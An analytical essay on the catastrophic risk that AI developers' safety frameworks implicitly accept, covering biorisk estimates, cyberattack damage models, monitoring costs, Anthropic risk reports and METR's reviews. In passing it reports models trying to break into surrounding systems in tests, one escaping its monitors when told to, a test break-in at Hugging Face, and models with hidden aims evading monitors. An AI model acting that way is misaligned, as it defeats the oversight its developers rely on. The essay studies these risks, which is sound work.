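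That reading probably overstates the effect of any single model. A forecaster who hears that AI has equalled the best virologists also learns that AI is advancing quickly in general, and may raise their estimate partly for that reason. Most of the experts expected these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, but tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched a top team by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that the risk has been near 1.5% since then. Alternatively, a high score on written questions may be weaker evidence of epidemic risk than they assumed.

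The median expert in the survey put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept model weights private and guarded against attempts to bypass the models' refusals, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, leaving 0.1 percentage points. Part of that reduction would come from the legal requirement, so a developer could not attribute all of it to its own filters.

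By the same experts' figures, a very capable model with these safeguards adds less risk than a weaker model without them. If risk grows in proportion to the share of people helped, a model that enables ten non-experts in a hundred adds about 0.2 points without safeguards, twice as much as a model that enables fifty with them. So if a developer releases every model below a ten-point threshold without safeguards, most of the biological risk it accepts may come from those models.

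### The laboratory trial of 2025

All these estimates assume that AI helps novices with laboratory work, but nobody had published a large test of that assumption until Hong and colleagues did in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks, a supplied laboratory and minimal instruction. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several of the language models then available, some with their biosecurity restrictions removed. The main measure was the share of participants who completed three basic laboratory tasks that represent steps in reconstructing a virus.

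Four of the 77 people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the group without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. A later analysis pooled the results of the individual tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty interval included no effect.

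The approximate 95% interval for AI's effect on the main outcome runs from ten percentage points worse to seven points better. The trial is evidence against a ten-point rise with the models of mid-2025, on these tasks and over eight weeks. It cannot exclude a rise of one or two points, and under Righetti's assumptions a one-point rise would add between one chance in 3,200 and one in 1,600 a year. His test is harder than the trial because it requires producing a complete virus over three months.

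The result is much weaker evidence about the models released since. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026. A better model could close the gap between good advice and good laboratory work, or leave it unchanged if the obstacle is manual skill. The volunteers also had no reason to persist as a determined attacker might, which would make an attacker more likely to succeed. But an attacker would have no supplied laboratory, which would make success less likely.

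In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up for the Forecasting Research Institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome. The median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. The virologists' inaccuracy matters for the estimates above, which rely on specialists to judge what share of novices could succeed.

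The forecasters then reconsidered the risk of an outbreak in 2028 that would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Although they had overestimated the uplift by a wide margin, they changed the forecast only slightly, presumably because they attributed little of the baseline risk to novices with AI.

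Parry and colleagues also asked how stronger results would change the forecasts. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it rose to 1.3%. The forecasters did not expect such results soon. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so if the internet-only group stayed near its present level, the uplift would be below ten points in 2030. On these forecasts, a developer that tied its safeguards to a ten-point uplift in such a trial would treat every model it released until then as below its threshold.

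### Comparing the estimates

The estimates can be compared by restating each as the yearly risk added by a ten-point rise in novices' success. For the last two rows, this assumes that risk grows in proportion to the rise.

| Estimate | Event | Baseline per year | Risk per year with uplift | Added per ten points of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, all changes | Epidemic of over 10,000 deaths, lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.05% (graduates 1% → 11%) | 0.9 points |
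| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% (same scenario) | 0.5 points |
| Righetti's inputs, graduates' success only | Same | 0.16% | 0.47% | 0.3 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic of over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.25% (half of non-experts can make influenza) | 0.2 points |
| Parry and colleagues | Outbreak of 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% (5% → 25% in a trial) | 0.2 points |

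All five put the added risk between one in 500 and one in 110 per year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Righetti drew on the institute's survey, recruited his superforecasters from its respondents, and showed his reviewers his own numbers. Medians also hide the spread among individual forecasts. In the follow-up survey, the middle half of the first forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

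The institute's baseline is higher than Righetti's, even though it counts only larger epidemics. Its question covers every human cause, including laboratory accidents and attacks by states or organised groups, while Righetti counts only lone attackers. Novices therefore account for a smaller share of the institute's total, so the same improvement in their skills raises that total by a smaller proportion. This is consistent with the forecast that a fivefold rise in laboratory success only about doubles the risk.

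Righetti's estimate depends most on whether AI makes people more willing to try. Without that effect and AI's help to other groups, his figure for ten points falls from 0.9 points to 0.3, close to the survey estimates. One reviewer thought AI would have a stronger catalytic effect than others believed, and another did not raise the willingness figures because doing so was "too speculative".

Unlike the other inputs, such as whether an attempt happens in a given year, the 40% chance that a known virus design could cause an epidemic reflects uncertainty about a fixed fact. When the institute asked experts about it, their answers clustered at the two extremes. On Righetti's numbers, the yearly risk in his AI scenario is roughly 2.6% if a suitable design exists, and close to zero if none does, until somebody discovers one. A company that accepts the averaged 1.05% is accepting one of these two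 risks without knowing which, and a run of years without an epidemic would give it little evidence about which one it faces.

### Whether the baseline is too high or too low

Sceptics point out that most biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019 involved agents that don't spread from person to person, and that the attacks killed nine people in total. Several of Righetti's reviewers thought his baseline too high for related reasons. One noted that most past bioterrorists were not trying to kill 10,000 people, and another thought it extremely unlikely that anyone without a STEM degree would make a meaningful attempt. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI and biological risk were nascent, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. The 2025 trial supports the criticism about novices, at least for the models it tested.

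The absence of such an epidemic over the past fifty years doesn't establish how high the yearly risk is, though. If the risk had been 0.15% a year, the chance of seeing no such epidemic in that time would be about 93%. At 1% a year, it would still be about 60%. Most of that record also comes from a time when making biological weapons was harder than it is now.

Other critics think the figures are too low. Public databases leave out plots that police stopped quietly or that attackers abandoned. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a plant poison. Public records show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told him they believed more than ten people a year intended to use it. He also warned his reviewers that multiplying a long series of probabilities tends to produce estimates that are too low, because people forget that anyone who has passed the early steps is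 more likely to pass the later ones.

Righetti's baseline estimate of deaths may also be too low. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses earlier long-range forecasts to derive the yearly probability that a genetically engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people. Superforecasters' answers implied 0.04% a year until 2030 and 0.06% for the two decades after. Experts' answers implied 0.18% and then 0.35%, though only 14 experts took part. Even the lowest of these figures corresponds to at least 32,000 expected deaths a year, sixteen times Righetti's baseline. The forecasts include states and organised groups, which he leaves out, but much of the gap comes from his model's assumption that 95% of epidemics would kill fewer than ten million people.

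The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, who warned against confidence in either direction because a model's impressive answers may not lead to results in the lab, and today's obstacles may not last. One participant observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 dated from 2024 and had tested models from 2022. The 2025 trial's results also lag behind current models, though by less.

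Righetti concludes that his scenario calls for targeted safeguards rather than drastic measures, since preventing tens of thousands of expected deaths a year has to compete with other public health priorities. In his model, counting only graduates' laboratory success, a ten-point rise leads to about one additional attempt by a capable graduate every 64 years, and one in five of these attempts causes an epidemic. For a model just below that ten-point rise to add less than a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic per year, his estimates would have to be wrong by enough that such attempts happened less than once every 200,000 years, or were far less likely to succeed.

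## Estimating the risk accepted by cyberattack and loss-of-control thresholds

Criminals attack computer networks every day, so analysts of cyber risk can start from real numbers of attackers, attempts and losses. Righetti, by contrast, could find only about two terrorists in thirty years who resembled the attackers he wanted to count. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, and developers describe the chance of one with words such as "low" and "very low". Outsiders can therefore say the most about ordinary cybercrime, which falls below most severity floors, and the least about loss of control, the danger that worries many developers most.

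### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

SaferAI, whose staff audited the twelve frameworks, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each model combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a kind of attack, and multiplies four quantities:

*expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success per attempt × damage per success*

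AI can raise any of the four factors. The team estimates the chance of success separately for each step of an attack, because a model may help a great deal with one step and hardly at all with another.

The team first estimates every quantity for attackers without AI, largely from data gathered before 2024. It then estimates how the quantities would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. The result is a curve relating benchmark score to annual damage.

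For one scenario, in which attackers use ransomware against small businesses, SaferAI took estimates from nine cybersecurity experts. The attackers are in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most important state operations. The experts gave a best guess and a range for each quantity, discussed their differences with superforecasters moderating, and then estimated again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so SaferAI used language models as stand-in experts for the other scenarios. On the scenario that both estimated, the language models roughly agreed with the human experts about probabilities but gave more cautious figures for the number of attackers and the damage.

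The table shows the calculation for the ransomware scenario at the three levels of AI that SaferAI compared. The inputs are invented for illustration.

| Invented inputs | No AI | Best AI agents of late 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
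| Expected damage per year | $4 million | $9 million | $60 million |

A developer that set its threshold just short of a perfect score would accept up to $56 million a year in added damage from this one kind of attack. Its tests might measure only a threefold rise in attackers' success rate, but the damage rises fifteenfold because there are also more attackers, each trying more often and taking more.

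SaferAI estimated that the AI agents of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that an agent that solved every task would raise it significantly further. In the ransomware scenario, the estimated damage was higher for stronger agents. It was also more uncertain, because the experts had seen what current agents could do but had to guess about stronger ones. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

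The comparisons between scores are more useful. Estimated damage in the ransomware scenario depended much more on BountyBench than on Cybench, so a developer that tied its threshold to Cybench could miss most of the change in risk. The step at which attackers most often fail also changed as the AI improved. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks refers to removing "existing bottlenecks". A model that removes one bottleneck leaves attackers facing the next, so the risk below that threshold depends on how hard the remaining steps are.

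These models are of little help in estimating the risk of the disasters that frameworks are meant to prevent. Even a thousand scenarios as costly as the invented one would add $56 billion in damage a year, less than the hundreds of billions that OpenAI sets as the minimum for a severe harm. A company with that minimum could tolerate this damage without breaking its own policy. To find its tolerance for a cyberattack that disables a country's power grid, an analyst would need to know how often such attacks happen, and there is again little data on them.

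### Asking experts for the total

Some critics of this method think experts would do at least as well if asked directly how much damage a model would cause in a year. An expert with a full description of a new model knows far more about it than two benchmark scores convey. Experts can also take into account that if an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will try it, victims will spend more on defence, and defenders will use the same AI to find their own flaws. SaferAI's models leave out these reactions because they treat the quantities as independent of one another and hold defences constant.

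The critics also suspect that the detailed method hides disagreement. If nine experts agree on every narrow question but would still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the structure of the model, which SaferAI chose.

SaferAI argues for breaking the estimate into steps, saying that experts find narrow questions easier and that people who give different totals may be imagining different attacks. A detailed model also shows which step contributes most of the risk, and so where a safeguard would help. Some older research on eliciting judgements supports breaking a question into parts, but SaferAI has not yet compared this approach with asking for the total directly, or checked its models against records of real incidents.

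The critics have the better case on the size of the total, because leaving out defenders' reactions could make it much too high or much too low. But a developer choosing where to set a threshold needs to know how the damage changes from one capability level to the next, and a single total for one AI model doesn't show that. Asking the same experts for totals at several capability levels would be an easy way to check the detailed risk model.

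### Astra at the Critical level

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached Critical, its highest cyber threshold, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. OpenAI reported that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had met some of the problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra also did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then saw it find and use previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser.

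SaferAI's approach uses a curve to estimate damage from benchmark scores, so two models with perfect scores would get the same estimate even if one were much more dangerous.

OpenAI set two main conditions for release. Its safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra for the attacks that define the Critical level, and to detect and contain harmful actions that Astra took on its own. The second condition also applied to OpenAI's internal use of the model. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model was Critical.

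OpenAI said it went ahead because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, contains an estimate of the remaining risk. OpenAI did publish test results, and the most relevant concern two factors in the formula for accepted risk: how much gets past the safeguards and how often a model misbehaves unprompted.

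In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around a model's refusals on cyber requests, Sol refused 59% and Astra 91.5%, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If Astra were five times as useful as Sol to an attacker who got through, the risk passing this layer of protection would be no lower than before. Other layers, such as automatic filters and the monitoring of suspicious accounts, reduce the risk further, but OpenAI did not state by how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports how often a model withstands every one of a given number of attacks. That measure is closer to what a risk estimate needs, because a real attacker can keep trying.

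To test its models' own behaviour, OpenAI gave them tasks that tempted them to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned problem. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also found that Astra could sometimes escape its monitors when testers instructed it to try, which weakens the evidence for containment.

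A developer's spending on safeguards can also be used to infer its risk tolerance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, as well as new monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. Suppose, with invented figures, that such monitoring costs $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster by one in 1,000. The cost then equals the expected saving, and a company that buys this much protection and no more has judged the next reduction in risk not worth its price. OpenAI reported how much computing power the monitoring uses but did not estimate how much it lowers the risk, so this calculation cannot be done for Astra.

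### No record of lost control

There are no crime statistics for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. As with epidemics, the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the yearly chance of one, and past models were less capable than today's. Smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's model during a test, help show how often a model takes a first wrong step, but not how often such a step would lead to a disaster.

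When a technology has a short track record, engineers in other fields estimate its risk by combining the failure rates of its components. Touzet and colleagues explain that this is hard for AI because training adjusts a vast number of values until the model performs well. Nobody designs the individual parts or knows what each one does, so there is no list of components with known failure rates. It is also uncertain whether a model will behave elsewhere as it does in a laboratory. SaferAI expects to treat loss of control more qualitatively than cyberattacks.

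Developers have instead offered reasoned arguments, with conclusions stated in words. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own, against their developer's intentions, in a way that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. That event is much broader than the catastrophe itself, since a harmful contribution may not lead to one, so a figure for its probability would not be the probability of a catastrophe.

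### What Anthropic's "low" could mean

Anthropic now makes this kind of argument in its regular Risk Reports. The second, a 186-page report published on 14 August 2026, covers the period to 15 July. In it, Anthropic separately assesses the risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. For each, it describes how the harm could occur, gives reasons to think the steps are unlikely, and rates the overall risk. The reasons concern what its models can do, how they tend to behave, and what its safeguards would catch. The February report, for instance, has appendices on the models' limited ability to reason out of view and on Anthropic's monitoring of their internal use.

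According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the rating for misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low" between the two reports. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" in August, but with less confidence than before because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

Words like "unlikely" have no agreed probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "unlikely" for any probability up to 33%, while US intelligence agencies use it for 20% to 45%. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to happen, and Anthropic judges each unlikely. At 25% each, which both conventions allow, the chance of all four is about 0.4%, or one in 256. At 5% each, which only the IPCC's allows, it is one in 160,000. Two readers could therefore accept the same argument and reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of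 625.

Both figures assume that the four steps are independent, but a model with harmful aims might also be the most likely to behave well in tests and avoid its monitors. If the first step has a 25% chance and each later step has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the total is about 13%. Assuming independence can therefore understate the risk when a single hidden cause could bring about every step.

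Anthropic could reduce the ambiguity without claiming to know an exact probability. Touzet and colleagues point to the British government's National Risk Register, which sorts threats into categories of likelihood. If Anthropic attached a range of probabilities to each of its ratings, readers could tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" meant a change from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100. For now, they know only that the rating rose. Anthropic has released more models since August, so the risk it will accept from misalignment is at least as high as whatever it means by "low".

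A rating can also be wrong because a safeguard is not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote its February report. It then raised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Any numerical estimate behind the original rating would have needed to allow for such lapses.

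### METR's verdict on the argument

Outside reviewers have checked parts of these reports and mainly criticized the reasoning. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR examined the part of February's report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR had access to private material, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review, but did not accept that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. By October, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, METR was questioning Anthropic's risk reporting method while agreeing that the risk was low.

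Those two positions are compatible. A reviewer may find a gap in the company's argument and still think the model is safe on other grounds, such as its own tests of how long a task the model can complete. But METR and Anthropic could each mean a different probability by "low", so their agreement is weaker support than agreement on a number would be. METR also depends on Anthropic for much of its evidence.

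On 5 November METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research, and this time the dispute was over a number. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration of its progress at "less than a factor of 2", and that its threshold for automated research applies at a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. It considered it plausible that Anthropic had passed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

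In Anthropic's example, a year of progress at double the normal pace increases effective computing power 81-fold, and a year at 1.97 times the normal pace would increase it about 76-fold. Nobody could measure progress precisely enough to tell those two years apart, so deciding whether the company had reached the threshold required judgement.

### Anthropic meets its research threshold

Within days of METR's review, Anthropic decided that it had passed the threshold. The change can be traced in the documents it filed with the American securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress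 and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

The policy allows this because the threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. It also requires that the trend seem likely to produce still greater acceleration. The day before the filing, Anthropic published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are consistent because the system card concerned a single model and the filing concerned the company's whole research effort.

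A threshold based on forecasts has an advantage because, by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research that caused it is months old. METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the end of the period it covered, enough time for more than seven months of ordinary progress at double the normal pace. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from reporting forecasts for future models, and that the company has not named those models or said how much acceleration it expects from them. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up its competitors.

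Faster research would have to go through more steps to cause a catastrophe than a novice would to make a virus, and nobody has measured the probability of those extra steps or the others on that route. The main worry is that safeguards will fall behind. If safeguards for a new level of capability take six months to develop and test, a company working at double speed will by then have models a full year of normal progress ahead. Anthropic told investors that its development might outrun its safety work, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It added that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. To calculate the risk that the threshold accepts, someone would have to estimate how often safeguards fall behind, how often that leads to a model that nobody controls, and how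 often such a model causes a disaster.

Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy commits it to plans such as recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and testing its models' aims more systematically. Anthropic recommends stricter measures to the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The threshold therefore implicitly accepts whatever risk of this kind remains when a company doubles its pace with those plans in place. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

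The Financial Times reported on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, published a statement condemning the company's pursuit of AI that can build itself. Its chairman, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting the same technology to potential investors as a competitive advantage.

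### Reading a tolerance from a leader's estimate

Tegmark's accusation suggests that if a company's leader has stated the chance of disaster and keeps developing AI, that figure might be the risk the company accepts. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%. On this reading, Anthropic accepts a 25% risk, which would make any argument about a one in 10,000 risk from a single model look absurd.

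Amodei's 25% was an estimate for AI as a whole, not for a single release. It includes every company's models, models that nobody has built yet, and what governments and criminals do with them. He gave no date, and a "very bad" outcome could include mass unemployment or a dictatorship as well as a catastrophe on the scale the frameworks address. If the 25% covers ten years and the industry makes 20 equally dangerous major releases a year, the risk per release is about 0.14%, or one in 700. Later models will presumably be more dangerous than early ones, so the risk wouldn't be spread equally, but the example shows that we can infer little about any single release decision from the total.

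The estimate can still show whether a leader's views are consistent. If each of those 200 releases added only one chance in a million, together they would add 0.02%, and almost all of the 25% would have to come from elsewhere. Someone who believes that current releases carry a tiny risk and that AI has a one-in-four chance of going very badly must expect that future models will be far more dangerous, or that assessments of individual models leave out large dangers. Either belief is reasonable, but a company that holds one should be able to explain when its ratings will start to rise.

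The risk a company accepts also depends on how much its participation changes the overall risk. A leader who thinks competitors would build the same systems with less care may believe that leaving the field would not lower the risk, and might raise it. Amodei has argued along these lines for years. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprinted, he described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company raises standards across the industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He wrote that this is "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". If Amodei put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% with Anthropic and 26% without it, then by his own estimates carrying on would reduce the risk by one percentage point, and he would not be accepting any added risk.

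The reply depends on how much the risk would change without Anthropic, which nobody can measure. An estimate of 25% is uncertain by far more than one percentage point, yet if the chance without Anthropic were 24%, its decision to continue would add a one-in-a-hundred chance of a very bad outcome for the whole world. Amodei, who made the estimate, also runs a company that earns money only if it continues. Every other developer can reason the same way, so each may sincerely believe that its own departure would change nothing, even though together they create the risk. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to coordinate its pace is consistent with this, since a joint slowdown could lower a risk that would remain if only one company withdrew.

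## How baselines, competitors and revisions move the accepted risk

Amodei argues for staying in the race by comparing a world with Anthropic to one without it. Developers make a similar comparison when they assess a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. The result depends heavily on which baseline they choose, and some baselines rise whenever anyone releases a stronger model. Developers have also revised their thresholds, and some have made their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

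### The same model against four baselines

In an invented example, a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by more than one percentage point. With its new model, 5% of novices succeed.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed without the new model | Added by the new model | Result under the one-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and papers only | 1% | 4 points | Needs stronger safeguards |
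| Internet search | 2% | 3 points | Needs stronger safeguards |
| The developer's previous model | 4.5% | 0.5 points | Passes |
| A rival's model, already released | 5.5% | −0.5 points | Passes |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. Compared with the rival's model, it even looks safer, although novices who use it are 2.5 times as likely to succeed as novices who use a search engine.

Developers use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. They write that most mature safety-critical industries instead judge a system's risk, both before and after safeguards, against criteria set in advance.

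Comparing the current risk with that of a world without AI measures the total danger AI has added, while comparing a model with rivals' models measures what would change if one company held that model back. A company needs the comparison with rivals to predict the effect of its own decision, but if it uses only that comparison, it won't find out that the total has become too high.

Some developers fix their baseline at a past date, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021. Such a baseline doesn't rise with each release, but it gets harder to test against. Search engines now show answers written by AI, so researchers who wanted a control group with only 2021 tools would have to recreate them. A fixed baseline also overstates what one company can prevent by withholding a model when an equally helpful one is available elsewhere.

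### Small increases that compound

Suppose every developer follows the rule that a new model may add at most 10% to the risk of the strongest model already available. If each release adds the full 10%, the first takes the risk to 1.1 times its starting level, the second to 1.21 times and the tenth to about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰). A risk that began at one in 1,000 per year ends at about one in 385, and no developer has broken the rule. If the limit were 10% above the original level, the second release would have broken it.

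Under this rule, the risk doubles about every seven releases. Each developer measures from the strongest model on the market, so different companies' increases build on one another. Five companies that each released two models a year, all at the limit, could take all ten steps in one year.

Ziosi and colleagues, citing Alaga and Chen, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. Experiments would not reveal each small increase. If 5% of novices succeed with one model and 5.5% with the next, researchers would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After ten such relative increases of 10%, about 13% would succeed, and a comparison with the starting model would need only about 200 people per group. A developer that kept comparing its models with an old one could therefore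 detect an increase that it would miss by comparing each model only with the previous one.

European transport regulators avoid this problem with a relative rule. Under the French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), a new system may be no riskier than the existing state of the art, so the rule permits no increases that could compound. The same rule would work badly for AI if "state of the art" meant the riskiest model any rival had released.

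### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

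The reason for this clause is that attackers can go elsewhere. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 30% of attempts and OpenAI's stop 90%. If the two models are equally useful to attackers, OpenAI's extra protection prevents little harm, because anyone it blocks can use the rival's model. OpenAI could cut its protection to 35% and still be more protective than the rival, though 65% of attempts on its own model would get through instead of 10%. If OpenAI's model were much more capable than the rival's, the same cut would add a lot of risk, and only the condition about overall risk would rule it out. That condition depends on the word "meaningfully", which has no numerical definition.

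Google DeepMind recommends some protections to the whole industry because they lose much of their value if other companies don't apply them, and it says its own adoption may depend on what others do. Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe can also make its decisions depend on competitors, because once a rival's model enables the same scenario, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely.

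Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix of commitments for models that reach its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary.

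Neither commitment applies if one competitor has an equally capable model and weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, so a single such competitor is enough to release it from its promise to delay. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Whether the commitments apply became a pressing question in November 2026, when the company declared that it had met the research threshold.

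Anthropic keeps some protections whatever its rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the main ones for chemical and biological weapons: filters on model inputs and outputs, access controls, and security against theft. A careless competitor may still affect whether Anthropic goes beyond these protections.

The policy also sets extra requirements for relying on marginal risk. If Anthropic judges that the industry's systems pose a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, the Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the directors. Outsiders would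 then at least learn that the company considered the total risk high, but not how high it could go before Anthropic stopped.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep risks below acceptable levels (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

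Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. Its old policy limited the absolute risk of its own models "without regard to" what other developers did, but society faces the combined risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while the others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

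A footnote in the old pledge allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The 2026 revision made this exception the general design of the policy.

Neither version gives a figure for acceptable risk, so nobody can calculate how much the accepted risk changed. Under the old rule, Anthropic's limit on its own models stood unless the company invoked the exception and met its conditions. Under the new one, the limit on its most capable models is firm only when Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are careful. If a rival is careless, which Anthropic considered likely, the company can now go ahead without departing from a stated limit. The accepted risk probably rose for that case, though by less than if the old pledge had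 been unconditional.

Anthropic remains free to pause, as it made explicit in April 2026. On 30 November, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This is a substantial restriction, and it didn't require a commitment to pause when a rival is careless. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so the pause shows what risk Anthropic was willing to accept that month and is little guide to what it would accept the next.

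### Whether a lone pause helps

The defence of the new policy is strongest for misuse. If several companies sell equally capable models, a terrorist will use whichever has the weakest safeguards, so one company's withdrawal changes little. The defence is much weaker for the danger that a company's own model escapes control. If Anthropic stopped training a model with harmful aims, that model could not cause a disaster, and customers switching to a competitor's product would not recreate the danger it posed.

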